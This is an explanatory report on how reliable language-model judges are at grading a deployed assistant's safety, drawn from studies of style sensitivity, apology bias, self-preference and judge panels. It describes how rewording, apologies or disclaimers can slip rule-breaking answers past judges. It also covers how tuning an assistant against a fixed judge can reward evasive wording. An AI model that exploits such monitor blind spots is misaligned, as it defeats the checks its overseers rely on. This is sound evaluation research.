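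On the bank's 200 answers, 2% would be four verdicts. But a new system prompt changes the wording throughout, as the rewrites by Eiras and colleagues did, rather than adding a passage to the original. The replies in the experiment were also either plainly harmful or refusals, so it provides little evidence about borderline answers. Zhou and colleagues used small and mid-sized models as judges, and the largest current models may be steadier.

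Passages that made a new claim as well as changing the tone had more effect. The most damaging one flipped 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts. Taking the majority of three runs only reduced this to 18.2%, because the judge made the same mistake nearly every time. A shorter rubric, which told the judge to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing and look only for specific harmful content, reduced the same model's flip rate to 1.7%. The original rubric had also told the judge to grade content rather than tone, so such an instruction doesn't always work.

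The bank could add a similar sentence to its rubric, but it must first decide whether style is ever relevant to its rules. If a rule requires a risk warning, an answer that loses its warning in a rewrite no longer complies, and a good judge should change its verdict. The rubric should also specify whether "this is not financial advice" excuses the recommendation that follows it. Under the bank's rule, the disclaimer presumably does not.

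### Apologies

Assistants often apologise when they refuse a request, so a judge may learn to associate apologies with safety. But an assistant can apologise and break a rule in the same answer, as in "I'm sorry, I can't give personal advice, but our Growth Fund is very popular with people your age."

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 language-model judges from 2023 and 2024 to choose the safer of two answers. They used 2,303 pairs of answers to prompts about topics such as misinformation and self-harm. In one test, they paired each answer with a copy that began with an apology. The correct verdict was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy almost every time. The paper's headline figure of 98% comes from this result.

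That figure overstates the practical problem, because even a faint preference for apologies can decide every comparison when two answers are otherwise identical. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also ran a more realistic test with answers from two different models, adding the apology to one model's answers and measuring how much its win rate changed. The win rate changed by at most 15 percentage points, and by more than two points for nine of the 11 judges. One judge, Command R, penalised apologies by eight points.

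A shift of 15 points could still reverse the bank's choice between two versions of its assistant if one apologises more than the other. The order of the answers had a larger effect, up to 29 points, but the bank can cancel much of it by running every comparison in both orders. Longer wording with the same meaning hardly mattered, and fake citations made some judges less favourable. The judges were comparing answers, so these results don't show how often an apology would change a yes-or-no verdict on a single answer.

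The judges agreed with the human majority on 62% to 71% of pairs, but those that agreed more often were not consistently less sensitive to irrelevant phrasing. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain that if most of the safe answers in a labelled test set contain an apology, a judge that merely rewards apologies will agree with people and appear competent. The bank's labelled answers should therefore include violations that begin with an apology and compliant answers that don't. A panel of three models, chosen partly because some of their biases pointed in opposite directions, was less sensitive than most single judges but still responded to apologies and to the order of the answers.

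### Near-chance accuracy on answers another judge had flagged

The worst figures for judges come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026), which concludes that judges perform only slightly better than a coin flip when researchers try to make a model produce harmful content. Schwinn and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to four open models, some directly and some with techniques for getting around refusals. A judge called StrongREJECT screened the answers, and people labelled only those it flagged as harmful.

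The paper's counts are inconsistent. Its introduction mentions 6,442 labels, but the two batches it describes, of 2,370 and 4,272, add up to 6,642. It also reverses two percentages, reporting the 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the total and the 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. The counts fit the paper's remark that the number of answers fell at each step from the least to the most harmful rating. So according to the human labels, StrongREJECT was wrong about 78% of the answers it flagged.

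Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier. They used 2,746 of the answers, half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would score 50%. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Accuracy varied with the type of harm, the technique and the model that wrote the answers. When the researchers asked for harmful content directly, the HarmBench classifier scored 45% on answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% on answers from Gemma-27B.

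A different cutoff would not have helped. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers, JailJudge scored a harmful answer higher than a harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the technique, while random scoring would do so 50% of the time. A vote among the judges would not have helped much either, because they tended to make the same mistakes. On answers that all the other judges got wrong, three of the judges were right only 17% to 30% of the time, compared with 51% to 59% overall.

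The screening made the sample hard, so these figures do not mean that a deployer's judge is no better than chance. A harmless answer entered the sample only if it looked harmful enough to mislead StrongREJECT. Nobody labelled the ordinary refusals and obviously harmless answers, which any judge would get right. To see how large this effect can be, suppose the bank has 1,000 answers, of which 100 are violations. A screening judge flags 80 of the violations and 45 compliant answers. The bank then tests another judge, which tends to make the same mistakes.

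| | On all 1,000 answers | On the 125 flagged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Violations the judge catches | 80 of 100 (80%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Compliant answers it passes | 855 of 900 (95%) | 9 of 45 (20%) |
| Average of the two rates | 87.5% | 55% |

The same judge seems to perform fairly well on the full set but is nearly useless on the flagged answers. Because people read only the answers that the screening judge flagged, they also cannot tell how many violations it missed, which was 20 in this example. A bank whose reviewers read only failed answers, as most of the EvalGen participants did, would collect labels with the same two problems.

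There are other reasons not to apply the result directly to the bank. None of the four judges was grading against a deployer's rule. The human labels counted an answer as harmful if it showed an intent to comply with the request, even if the instructions would not have worked, so a judge with a different definition of harm could disagree with the labels without misreading the answer. Most of the answers came from attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, while a deployer's test also contains ordinary questions.

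The comparison between models is more relevant to a deployer, because a judge's error rates may change when a bank replaces its assistant's underlying model. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy differed by 13 points between two models given the same kind of direct request, though the size of the gap is uncertain because the screening may have affected the two sets of answers differently.

### A test kit for judges

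A deployer can run many of these tests with the Judge Reliability Harness, free software from the research organisation RAND. The program takes answers with known labels, uses a language model to produce altered versions, and checks whether the judge gives the correct verdict. A person can correct or reject the altered versions before the judge grades them.

| Test | What changes | What the verdict should do |
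|---|---|---|
| Layout | Blank lines, spaces or indentation | Stay the same |
| Paraphrase | Wording and sentence structure | Stay the same |
| Length | The answer becomes longer or shorter with the same facts | Stay the same |
| Repetition | Nothing | Stay the same |
| Label flip | The answer now breaks the rule, or no longer does | Change |

The label-flip test is essential because a judge that passed everything would never change its verdict on the other four tests. For the bank, a reviewer could turn a compliant explanation of bonds into a violation by adding "ours would be a good place to start". For graders that give scores, the program can also generate answers for each point on the scale.

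*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) used the software to test GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges, and found that none was reliable on every benchmark. The share of correct verdicts on two safety benchmarks, averaged over the four judges, was as follows.

| Test | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of layout change | 50% to 62% | 73% to 83% |
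| Paraphrase | 72% | 58% |
| Longer answer | 77% | 65% |
| Label flip | 63% | 50% |
| Repetition | 68% | 83% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changing an answer's layout reduces judges' accuracy more than changing its wording. This was true on HarmBench and on a set of student essays, but paraphrasing did more harm on FORTRESS, a benchmark about national security and public safety. The evidence for either pattern is thin because they used only ten items from each of these benchmarks. They also don't report the judges' accuracy on the unaltered answers, so some of the apparent harm may be mistakes that the judges would have made anyway. On HarmBench, for example, the judges did worse on exact repetitions than on paraphrases.

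They also edited records of AI agents at work, turning 16 into violations and 16 into compliant records. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet in this test, missed five of the 16 violations, while the other three judges missed two each. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged four compliant records, and the others one each. Again, differences this small could be chance. A more informative result is that reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 records that the software had turned into violations, partly because the editing model tended to avoid writing them. A deployer should expect to check altered answers by hand, especially those changed into violations.

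### Rechecking the judge after the application changes

The bank's judge from the earlier example passed 10 of 20 violations and wrongly flagged 6 of 180 compliant answers, for a pass rate of 92%. Suppose the warmer assistant commits just as many violations, but its tone leads the judge to pass 15 of them and flag only four compliant answers. The judge now passes 191 of 200 answers, or 95.5%, so the assistant clears Litmus's default threshold without having improved. The HarmBench classifier's errors shifted in the same way, on a larger scale, when it graded stories, with more misses and fewer false alarms.

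In general, if a share v of the answers are violations, a change in the judge's error rates moves the pass rate by

v × (rise in miss rate) − (1 − v) × (rise in false-alarm rate)

When violations are rare, the first term is small. If 2% of the answers are violations and the miss rate jumps from 50% to 75%, the judge misses 50% more violations, but the pass rate rises by only half a percentage point, which hardly anyone would notice. A steady pass rate is therefore no evidence that the judge still works.

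False alarms, in which the judge fails a good answer, can hide a real improvement. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a new version raises the true share of good answers by two points, to 65%. The judge's other errors shrink the measured gain to 1.7 points. The judge also wrongly fails three more of every hundred good answers from the new version than from the old one, which lowers the new version's score by 1.95 points (3 × 0.65), so it appears to be 0.25 points worse. A judge with a high error rate can still rank chatbots correctly if it treats every candidate alike, but not if it passes one candidate's style more readily.

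The danger is greater when the bank uses the judge to improve the assistant. If its staff keep editing the system prompt until the pass rate rises, they may end up with an assistant that breaks the rules in wording the judge misses, rather than one that follows them. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) relates this to a known problem in training, where a model optimised against a fixed scoring model eventually gets worse while its score keeps rising.

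A calibration set is a collection of outputs graded by both people and the judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that reusing the judge's error rates from one calibration set for every later version is justified only if those rates are effectively the same for each underlying model. It also finds that even moderate differences can distort the results, particularly in comparisons between models. Statistical corrections that use old error rates have the same limitation.

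The bank should recheck the judge whenever it changes the model, the system prompt, or the tone or format of the answers. Its reviewers should label a random sample of the new answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the sample must include answers that the judge passed. If violations are rare, this sample will contain too few to measure the miss rate. The bank can add to it by rewriting violations from earlier tests in the new style, as Eiras and colleagues did with harmful answers. A reviewer should then confirm that each rewritten answer still breaks the rule. Fifty such answers would probably reveal a rise in the miss rate from 12% to 36%, but not a change of a few percentage points.

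A change in the judge can also move the scores, as *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) warns, so the bank should keep the old assistant's answers and run the judge on them again. If the verdicts on those answers change by more than rerun noise, the provider has probably updated the judge. If they are stable but the new assistant has a different pass rate, either its compliance has changed or the judge is responding to its style, and the bank needs the human labels on the new answers to tell which.

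## Experiments on judges that grade their own model family

The bank may run its assistant and its judge on the same language model, since one contract can cover both. If the judge misses more violations in that model's answers than in equally bad answers from other models, the assistant's pass rate will be too high. Researchers call this leniency self-preference, and they usually apply the term to leniency toward other models from the same developer too.

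### Separating bias from quality and leniency

How often a judge prefers its own answers is a poor measure of bias, because those answers may be better or worse than the others. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written them. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers, but the judges as a group also ranked it first by a wide margin, so its answers may have been better. Qwen3.8-27B preferred its own answer in only 18.8% of comparisons, yet it ranked its answers higher than the other judges did.

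A judge may also be lenient toward every model. To separate this leniency from bias, Pombal and colleagues consider only the criteria that an output really failed, and calculate how often the judge misses these failures for each model that wrote the outputs. They then divide the judge's miss rate on its own outputs by its average miss rate on outputs from unrelated models. A second ratio does the same for outputs from other models in the judge's family.

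Suppose the bank builds four versions of its assistant, and compliance staff find 20 violations in each.

| Model behind the assistant | Violations | Judge passes | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's own model | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Another model from the same family | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Unrelated model A | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| Unrelated model B | 20 | 3 | 15% |

The average miss rate for the unrelated models is 20%, so the judge's ratio is 40/20 = 2 for itself and 30/20 = 1.5 for its family. A judge that missed eight violations in every version would be a poor judge, but its ratio would be 1 because it wouldn't favor any model. If the judge raises no false alarms, it will report 12 violations for the version built on its own model and 15 or 17 for the unrelated ones, although all four versions contain the same number of violations.

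### Criteria that a program can check

The ratio is only as reliable as the reference labels, and both people and language models make mistakes when labeling. Pombal and colleagues therefore began with two benchmarks where a program can determine the correct verdict. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and each criterion is whether the submitted code passes a particular hidden test. Pombal and colleagues used 177 problems with 5,685 tests.

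Twelve models from five families produced the outputs, and each model graded all of them. The table also includes HealthBench, a medical benchmark with no programmatic check. In each cell, the first number is the judge's ratio for itself and the second is its ratio for its family.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 / 1.03 | 1.54 / 1.27 | 1.16 / 1.22 |
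| Gemma 3 12B | 1.03 / 1.04 | 0.97 / 0.94 | 1.03 / 1.02 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 / 1.03 | 1.03 / 1.04 | 1.10 / 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.05 / 1.06 | 1.17 / 1.20 | 0.80 / 0.78 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 / 1.11 | 1.34 / 1.20 | 0.71 / 0.72 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.06 / 1.07 | 2.21 / 1.41 | 0.96 / 1.00 |
| Qwen3 30B | 1.05 / 1.04 | 1.08 / 1.15 | 1.06 / 1.05 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 / 1.18 | 0.83 / 1.18 | 1.12 / 1.06 |
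| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 / 1.50 | 5.97 / 8.95 | 1.00 / 1.10 |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 / 1.16 | 20.15 / 11.91 | 1.54 / 1.37 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 / 1.07 | 1.71 / 1.70 | 0.90 / 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 / 1.10 | 1.78 / 1.62 | 0.93 / 0.89 |

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges have a ratio above 1 for themselves, but the excess is statistically significant only for Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is based on seven misses among only 32 failures, so its true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.5. On LiveCodeBench, eight judges have ratios significantly above 1.

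More reasoning did not make the judges fairer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded IFEval with a set level of reasoning effort instead of its default, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6. The format of the verdict mattered more. Self-preference was much stronger when judges picked the better of two outputs than when they gave yes-or-no verdicts. It was also slightly stronger when judges graded one criterion at a time than when they graded all of them together, but the difference was too small to justify giving the judge a long list of rules.

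### The error rates behind GPT-5's ratio of 20

The absolute miss rates are quite different from 2% and 0.1%, which would also give a ratio of 20 but which a bank could reasonably ignore. One might expect rates like those because GPT-5 gave the correct verdict on 97% of LiveCodeBench criteria.

| Judge on LiveCodeBench | Miss rate on its own failures | Average miss rate on unrelated models' failures | Ratio |
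|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.2% | 67.8% | 1.17 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.7% | 61.5% | 0.97 |

When GPT-5 judged its own code, it marked 128 of the 337 failed tests (38%) as passed. These mistakes barely affect its overall accuracy because the unrelated models' code failed 17,722 tests, and GPT-5 caught nearly all of those failures.

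Gemma 3 12B has almost no self-preference, but it misses about six in ten failures regardless of the code's source. A bank that chose its judge by the self-preference ratio alone would prefer Gemma to GPT-5. If the bank is testing a single assistant, it needs the judge's miss rate on that assistant's answers, and that rate already includes any self-preference. The ratio matters when the bank compares assistants built on different models or relies on a miss rate measured on another model's outputs.

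GPT-5's 38% may also overstate its bias, because a strong programmer's mistakes tend to be subtle. Pombal and colleagues checked this by grouping the programs by how accurately all 12 judges graded them. GPT-5's ratio was about 14 and 15 in two of the harder groups and 7 in an easier one. In the easiest group that contained any of its failures, about a fifth of the total, GPT-5 passed none of them.

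They also compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both models' code had failed. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen3 235B. Two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, and one reason may be easier to spot, so some of the difference may still be due to difficulty. But these lower ratios are better estimates of GPT-5's self-preference on code than the ratio of 20.

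The family ratio of 11.9 is doubtful. It implies that GPT-5 passed about 22% of the failures of GPT-oss-120B, its only relative in the study, but the paper's direct comparison of the two models implies about 7%. Even 7% is well above the 1.9% for unrelated models, so there is still evidence that GPT-5 is lenient toward its relative, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that much of the earlier evidence for self-preference comes from hard questions. A judge that can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which of two answers is better, so it will sometimes choose its own wrong answer by accident. They replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also wrong or inferior, and asked the judge to choose again. Only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference was specific to the judges'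 own answers. For example, a judge that picked its own wrong answer 40% of the time would typically pick another model's wrong answer about 36% of the time.

This is a strong objection to studies that only count votes for a judge's own answers. It applies less to Pombal and colleagues, who already compare a judge's own failures with those of other models. Roytburg and colleagues also tested mostly older models, and some of them still had a substantial bias. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own wrong answers by 19 percentage points more than it favoured the substitutes.

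### Medical criteria without a programmatic check

HealthBench is closer to a deployer's rules because its criteria require judgement. It has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 human-written criteria, covering subjects from factual accuracy to tone. Pombal and colleagues had no human verdicts on the answers, so they used the majority vote of five judges, one from each family, as the reference. HealthBench is therefore weaker evidence than the other two benchmarks, because the five judges could all overlook the same fault.

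The vote also includes the tested judge's own family, which can hide some of the judge's bias. When the researchers rebuilt the reference without that family, GPT-oss-120B's ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26 and GPT-5's from 1.54 to 1.67. With the original reference, GPT-5 passed 8.3% of its own failures and 5.4% of those by unrelated models. Llama 4 Maverick passed a smaller share of its own failures (17.0%) than of unrelated models' failures (24.1%). Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 4.5 also graded their own failures more strictly, so a bank can't assume that every judge favours its own model.

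To measure the effect on scores, the researchers subtracted the reference score from the judge's score for each model, then corrected for the judge's average leniency. Gemma 3 4B, the least accurate of the 12 judges, gave itself a bonus of almost 11 points out of 100. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points, and Gemma 3 12B penalized itself by about two points. Llama 4 Scout gave itself a 2.6-point bonus even though it missed a smaller share of its own failures than of other models' failures. Its answers failed so many criteria that it still missed more failures in total when grading itself. A ratio below 1 therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge scores its own model fairly.

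### Rules about what an answer must not do

Some HealthBench criteria are negative, which means they describe a fault that loses an answer points. These are the closest match to a deployer's prohibitions. "The answer recommends a product" would be a negative criterion for the bank.

Pombal and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 211,872 verdicts to find out which kinds of criteria increase self-preference. Negative criteria raised a judge's odds of overlooking a failure about 8% more for its own outputs than for other outputs. If a judge misses 10% of failures, an increase of that size would raise its miss rate to about 10.7%. The effect is probably real but small, with a plausible range of roughly 1% to 16%. Criteria about emergency referrals approximately doubled the odds, though that estimate is much less precise.

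The paper doesn't establish why negative criteria are more vulnerable. One possible explanation is that a judge can only fail an answer on a prohibition if it detects the violation. A judge that misses the relevant sentence will wrongly fail an answer that was required to tell the user to see a doctor, but will wrongly pass one that was forbidden to recommend a product. A judge may be more likely to miss phrases that it would have written itself, such as "many customers in your position choose our Growth Fund". Nobody has tested this explanation on these criteria.

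### Self-preference in safety grading

More direct evidence about safety comes mainly from medicine and mental health. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations. Four models then answered each conversation. To be safe, an answer had to acknowledge the missing information or avoid a confident conclusion. The same four models graded all 200 answers.

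After Afrasyab adjusted for each judge's general leniency and how well each model answered, models still tended to receive more favourable verdicts from judges made by the same provider. For GPT-5.5, the difference was about ten percentage points. To check whether this could be chance, he recalculated the effect for all 24 ways of pairing the four judges with the four models. The p-value was 0.04, about the lowest possible with 24 pairings. The experiment is small, and he added this analysis after reviewers' comments, but the effect was large enough that excluding a model's own provider's judge changed which model seemed safest.

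Ansari and colleagues have far more data. For each answer, they compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank given by the other seven models. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places in a list of eight, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the grading criteria hardly changed the average. Self-preference was about half as large in simulated conversations with patients.

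However, ranks cannot be converted into miss rates. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.2 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a scale from 0 to 5. Such a judge would favour its own model in a comparison but might well fail that model's answers against a fixed threshold. The physicians had also not finished reviewing the answers, so the results show that each judge differed from the others about its own work, but not which judge was right.

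Smaller studies give mixed results. In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026), GPT-4o scored GPT-5's answers 0.85 points higher than people did, but scored open models' answers about the same as people did or lower. The comparison with human scores makes this fairly good evidence of family bias. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), which concerns psychological safety, a Gemini judge gave its own outputs an average of 4.14, while GPT-5 and Claude gave them 3.16. GPT-5 and Claude were slightly harsh on their own outputs. But the Gemini judge flagged only 9.7% of replies to people in crisis as failures, compared with 30.8% for Claude, so its higher scores for its own outputs partly reflect general leniency.

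*MHSafeEval* (2026) looked for family bias in the grading of AI counsellors and found none. The two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, agreed on whether a reply was harmful for 60% of replies from GPT-3.5 and 62% of those from Gemini 2.5. This is weak evidence against self-preference, because agreement rates don't show which judge was more lenient, and such frequent disagreement could easily hide a modest bias.

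None of these studies graded outputs against a deployer's own rules, so we can only infer that the bank's judge would favour its own family when grading fund recommendations. The bank can test this by giving violations its staff have already labelled to two judges, one from the assistant's model family and one from another. Again, fifty violations would reveal only a large difference. If the related judge misses more violations, the bank should use the other one, whether the cause is bias or lower general accuracy.

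### Possible causes

One explanation for the bias is that a judge recognises its own writing. Pombal and colleagues asked each of nine open models whether it had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that a judge correctly recognised as its own and 0.72 for its other outputs. The difference was smaller on HealthBench and too small to be conclusive on IFEval. These results don't prove that recognition causes the bias, because recognition and leniency could have a common cause, such as a familiar style of code.

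Experiments with labels have had conflicting results. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) concludes that a judge's grades depend on whether the work is labeled as its own or another model's. But when Ansari and colleagues revealed the name of the model behind each answer, average self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. A judge may connect a model name with itself less readily than a label saying that it wrote the text. Hiding the assistant's name from the judge is easy but unlikely to solve the problem, since the bias was slightly stronger when names were hidden.

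A judge might instead favour text that seems familiar because it resembles the judge's training data. Researchers measure familiarity with perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict a text. When Pombal and colleagues compared outputs that were all highly predictable to the judge, the ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench and 1.03 on HealthBench, so familiarity doesn't seem to explain all of the bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* reaches a similar conclusion from an experiment that removed differences in writing style. Judges no longer showed significant self-preference once the researchers controlled for the quality of the work and each judge's strictness.

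Shared training could lead related models to favor the same kinds of answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to other models in their families, and suggests that common data or architecture may produce a shared "evaluation lens". *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found some self-preference both in models that had only been pretrained and in models trained further to follow instructions, so the later training can't be the only source.

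Two models can also be related when different companies sell them. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favour models trained on synthetic data from the judge itself, from a model that inherits from the judge or that the judge inherits from, or from another model in the judge's family. If the bank fine-tunes an open model on sample answers written by GPT-5 and then uses GPT-5 as the judge, the assistant has learned from the judge's writing. The bank can check its own fine-tuning data, but it may not be able to find out what data the original developer used.

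The last explanation is that the judge shares the misunderstanding that led to the mistake, which can happen even if it has no preference for its own family's answers. A model that misunderstands a programming problem may write faulty code and later approve it for the same reason. Likewise, a model that doesn't consider "popular with people your age" a recommendation may use the phrase as an assistant and pass it as a judge. Rewriting the answer in another style would not help, but using a judge from another family might, unless that judge shares the misunderstanding.

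### Panels of judges from different families

A panel limits the influence of any one judge. Suppose the bank takes the majority verdict of three judges. The one related to the assistant misses 40% of violations, and the other two miss 20% each. If their mistakes are independent, the panel misses 16.8%. Replacing the related judge with an unrelated one that also misses 20% would reduce this to 10.4%. Excluding related judges, if the bank can, is therefore better than relying on the other judges to outvote them.

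Pombal and colleagues tested a panel with the largest judge from each of the five families. The table compares each member's ratio on LiveCodeBench with the panel's ratio for that member's code.

| Whose code | That model as the only judge | Panel of five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |

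The panel reduced the ratio significantly for every member except Qwen3 235B. On IFEval, where there was less bias to remove, none of the reductions was individually significant.

The remaining 4.18 for GPT-5 probably isn't all self-preference. GPT-5 has one vote in five, so at least two unrelated judges must also be wrong before the panel passes GPT-5's faulty code. Its failures may be harder for any judge to detect. The panel's ratio of 0.41 for Gemma's code fits this explanation, since weaker models tend to make more obvious mistakes.

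How to choose the panel's members is less clear. Pombal and colleagues conclude that accurate judges matter most and that diversity of model families helps less. But their analysis of 2,497 possible panels averages the members' individual ratios instead of measuring how each panel would vote, so it can't show which combination works best. More usefully, they found that removing criteria on which the judges often disagreed reduced self-preference on IFEval. The bank shouldn't drop a safety rule because judges disagree on it, but it can have a person read the answers on which judges from different families disagree.

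Some safety benchmarks already use judges from several model families. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to grade replies to 500 prompts about risks to children. GPT-5.4 was also one of the seven models tested. Failure rates ranged from 2% to 58%. Leniency by one of the three judges is unlikely to explain so wide a range, but it could affect a deployer's choice between two models with similar rates.

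Panels help least when every judge makes the same mistake. Pombal and colleagues looked at criteria that all 12 models had failed, so the correct verdict was always "not satisfied". The five judges still agreed more than chance would predict about which outputs passed, so they must have wrongly passed many of the same ones.

Judges may also share a more lenient standard than human experts. In Afrasyab's study, the four judges each accepted between 66% and 84% of 50 sampled answers, while two independent clinicians accepted 52% and 70%. If the stricter clinician was right, a majority vote among the judges would pass too many unsafe answers, however many model families the judges came from.

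*OSReward* (2026), a study of judges that grade AI agents operating computers, found that judges from every model family made the same mistake of accepting unfinished tasks as complete. This was the judges' most common error, and they relied much more on the agent's account of its work than on the screenshots. The paper suggests that explicitly telling a judge to verify completion may help more than adding judges, but does not test this. An apology or disclaimer before a fund recommendation could similarly mislead a whole panel of judges.

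## What a pass rate from an imperfect judge can support

No choice of judge or panel removes every error, so the bank has to work out what its pass rate means when some of the verdicts are wrong. The judge's flags come from two sources: violations that it catches and compliant answers that it flags by mistake. If v is the share of answers that break the rule, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, the judge flags a share

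r = v(1 − m) + (1 − v)f

In the 200-answer test, v was 10%, m was 50% and f was 3.3%, so r is 5% + 3% = 8%, or 16 flags. A bank that knows r, m and f can solve the equation for the violation rate:

v = (r − f) / (1 − m − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, from a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for language-model judges. The paper counts correct answers as positive, so its "sensitivity" is 1 − f in the notation used here and its "specificity" is 1 − m.

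The corrected figure still applies only to the test conversations. The bank chose how many of those were malicious, borderline or benign, and its customers will send a different mix.

### How far the flag rate is from the violation rate

The table applies the first equation to the bank's judge.

| True violation rate | Share the judge flags | Reported pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.3% | 96.7% |
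| 2% | 4.3% | 95.7% |
| 6.25% | 6.25% | 93.75% |
| 10% | 8.0% | 92.0% |
| 20% | 12.7% | 87.3% |
| 40% | 22.0% | 78.0% |

This judge overstates violations when fewer than about 6% of answers break the rule, because false alarms then outnumber misses. Above that rate it understates them. The crossover is at f / (m + f), so it varies by judge.

The flag rate also understates improvement. With a judge that misses 50% of violations, each one-point drop in the true violation rate lowers the flag rate by only 1 − m − f, or 0.47 points. If the bank cuts violations from 20% to 10%, the flag rate falls by 4.7 points, so a successful repair can look disappointing.

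### No flags in 300 tests

Suppose the bank runs 300 new conversations and the judge flags none of them. With a perfect judge, this would be good evidence that the violation rate is below about 1%. If the rate were 1%, the chance of no violations in 300 conversations would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

The bank's judge catches only half of all violations, so the same result is compatible with a violation rate of up to about 2%. That estimate of one half is uncertain because it comes from only 20 violations, of which the judge caught 10. A judge with a true catch rate of 30% would still catch at least 10 out of 20 about one time in twenty. With that judge, the limit would be 1% / 0.3, or about 3.3%.

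The false-alarm rate doesn't affect these limits, but it makes the absence of flags suspicious. At 3.3%, the judge should have flagged about ten compliant answers. Even if its true false-alarm rate were 1.2%, near the lowest value consistent with 6 false alarms in 180 answers, the chance of no flags at all would be under 3%. The judge has probably changed, or the software is recording unreadable verdicts as passes. In either case, the old miss rate may no longer apply, which would invalidate all three limits.

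The correction would give a violation rate of −7% here, which is impossible, so the bank could tell that something was wrong. But the code that Lee and colleagues published replaces negative estimates with zero, so a bank that used it without checking might report that its assistant never breaks the rules. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a film catalogue where one of the judge's two error rates was estimated from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

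### Fixing only what the judge flags

In the original test, the judge caught 10 violations, missed 10 and wrongly flagged 6 compliant answers. Suppose the bank's developers rewrite the system prompt until all 16 flagged answers pass, and nothing else changes.

| | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Violations the judge flags | 10 | 0 |
| Violations the judge passes | 10 | 10 |
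| Reported pass rate | 92% | 100% |
| True share of compliant answers | 90% | 95% |

The assistant has improved, since half the violations are gone. But the reported pass rate was two points too high before the repair and is now five points too high, and the developers have nothing left to investigate. The correction can't account for the remaining violations because it assumes that the judge misses half of them. The repair removed every violation the judge could catch, so the judge misses all the rest.

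A real repair would probably fix some of the missed violations too, because a new instruction affects more than 16 answers. New test conversations would help less than one might expect, because the assistant will again use phrases that the judge misses, so somebody has to read answers that passed.

### The uncertainty in a corrected rate

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. For a corrected violation rate, it has to allow for chance in the test answers and in the labelled answers that supplied m and f. With N test answers, A labelled violations and B labelled compliant answers, the interval that Lee and colleagues use is approximately

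v ± 1.96 × √[ r(1 − r)/N + v² × m(1 − m)/A + (1 − v)² × f(1 − f)/B ] / (1 − m − f)

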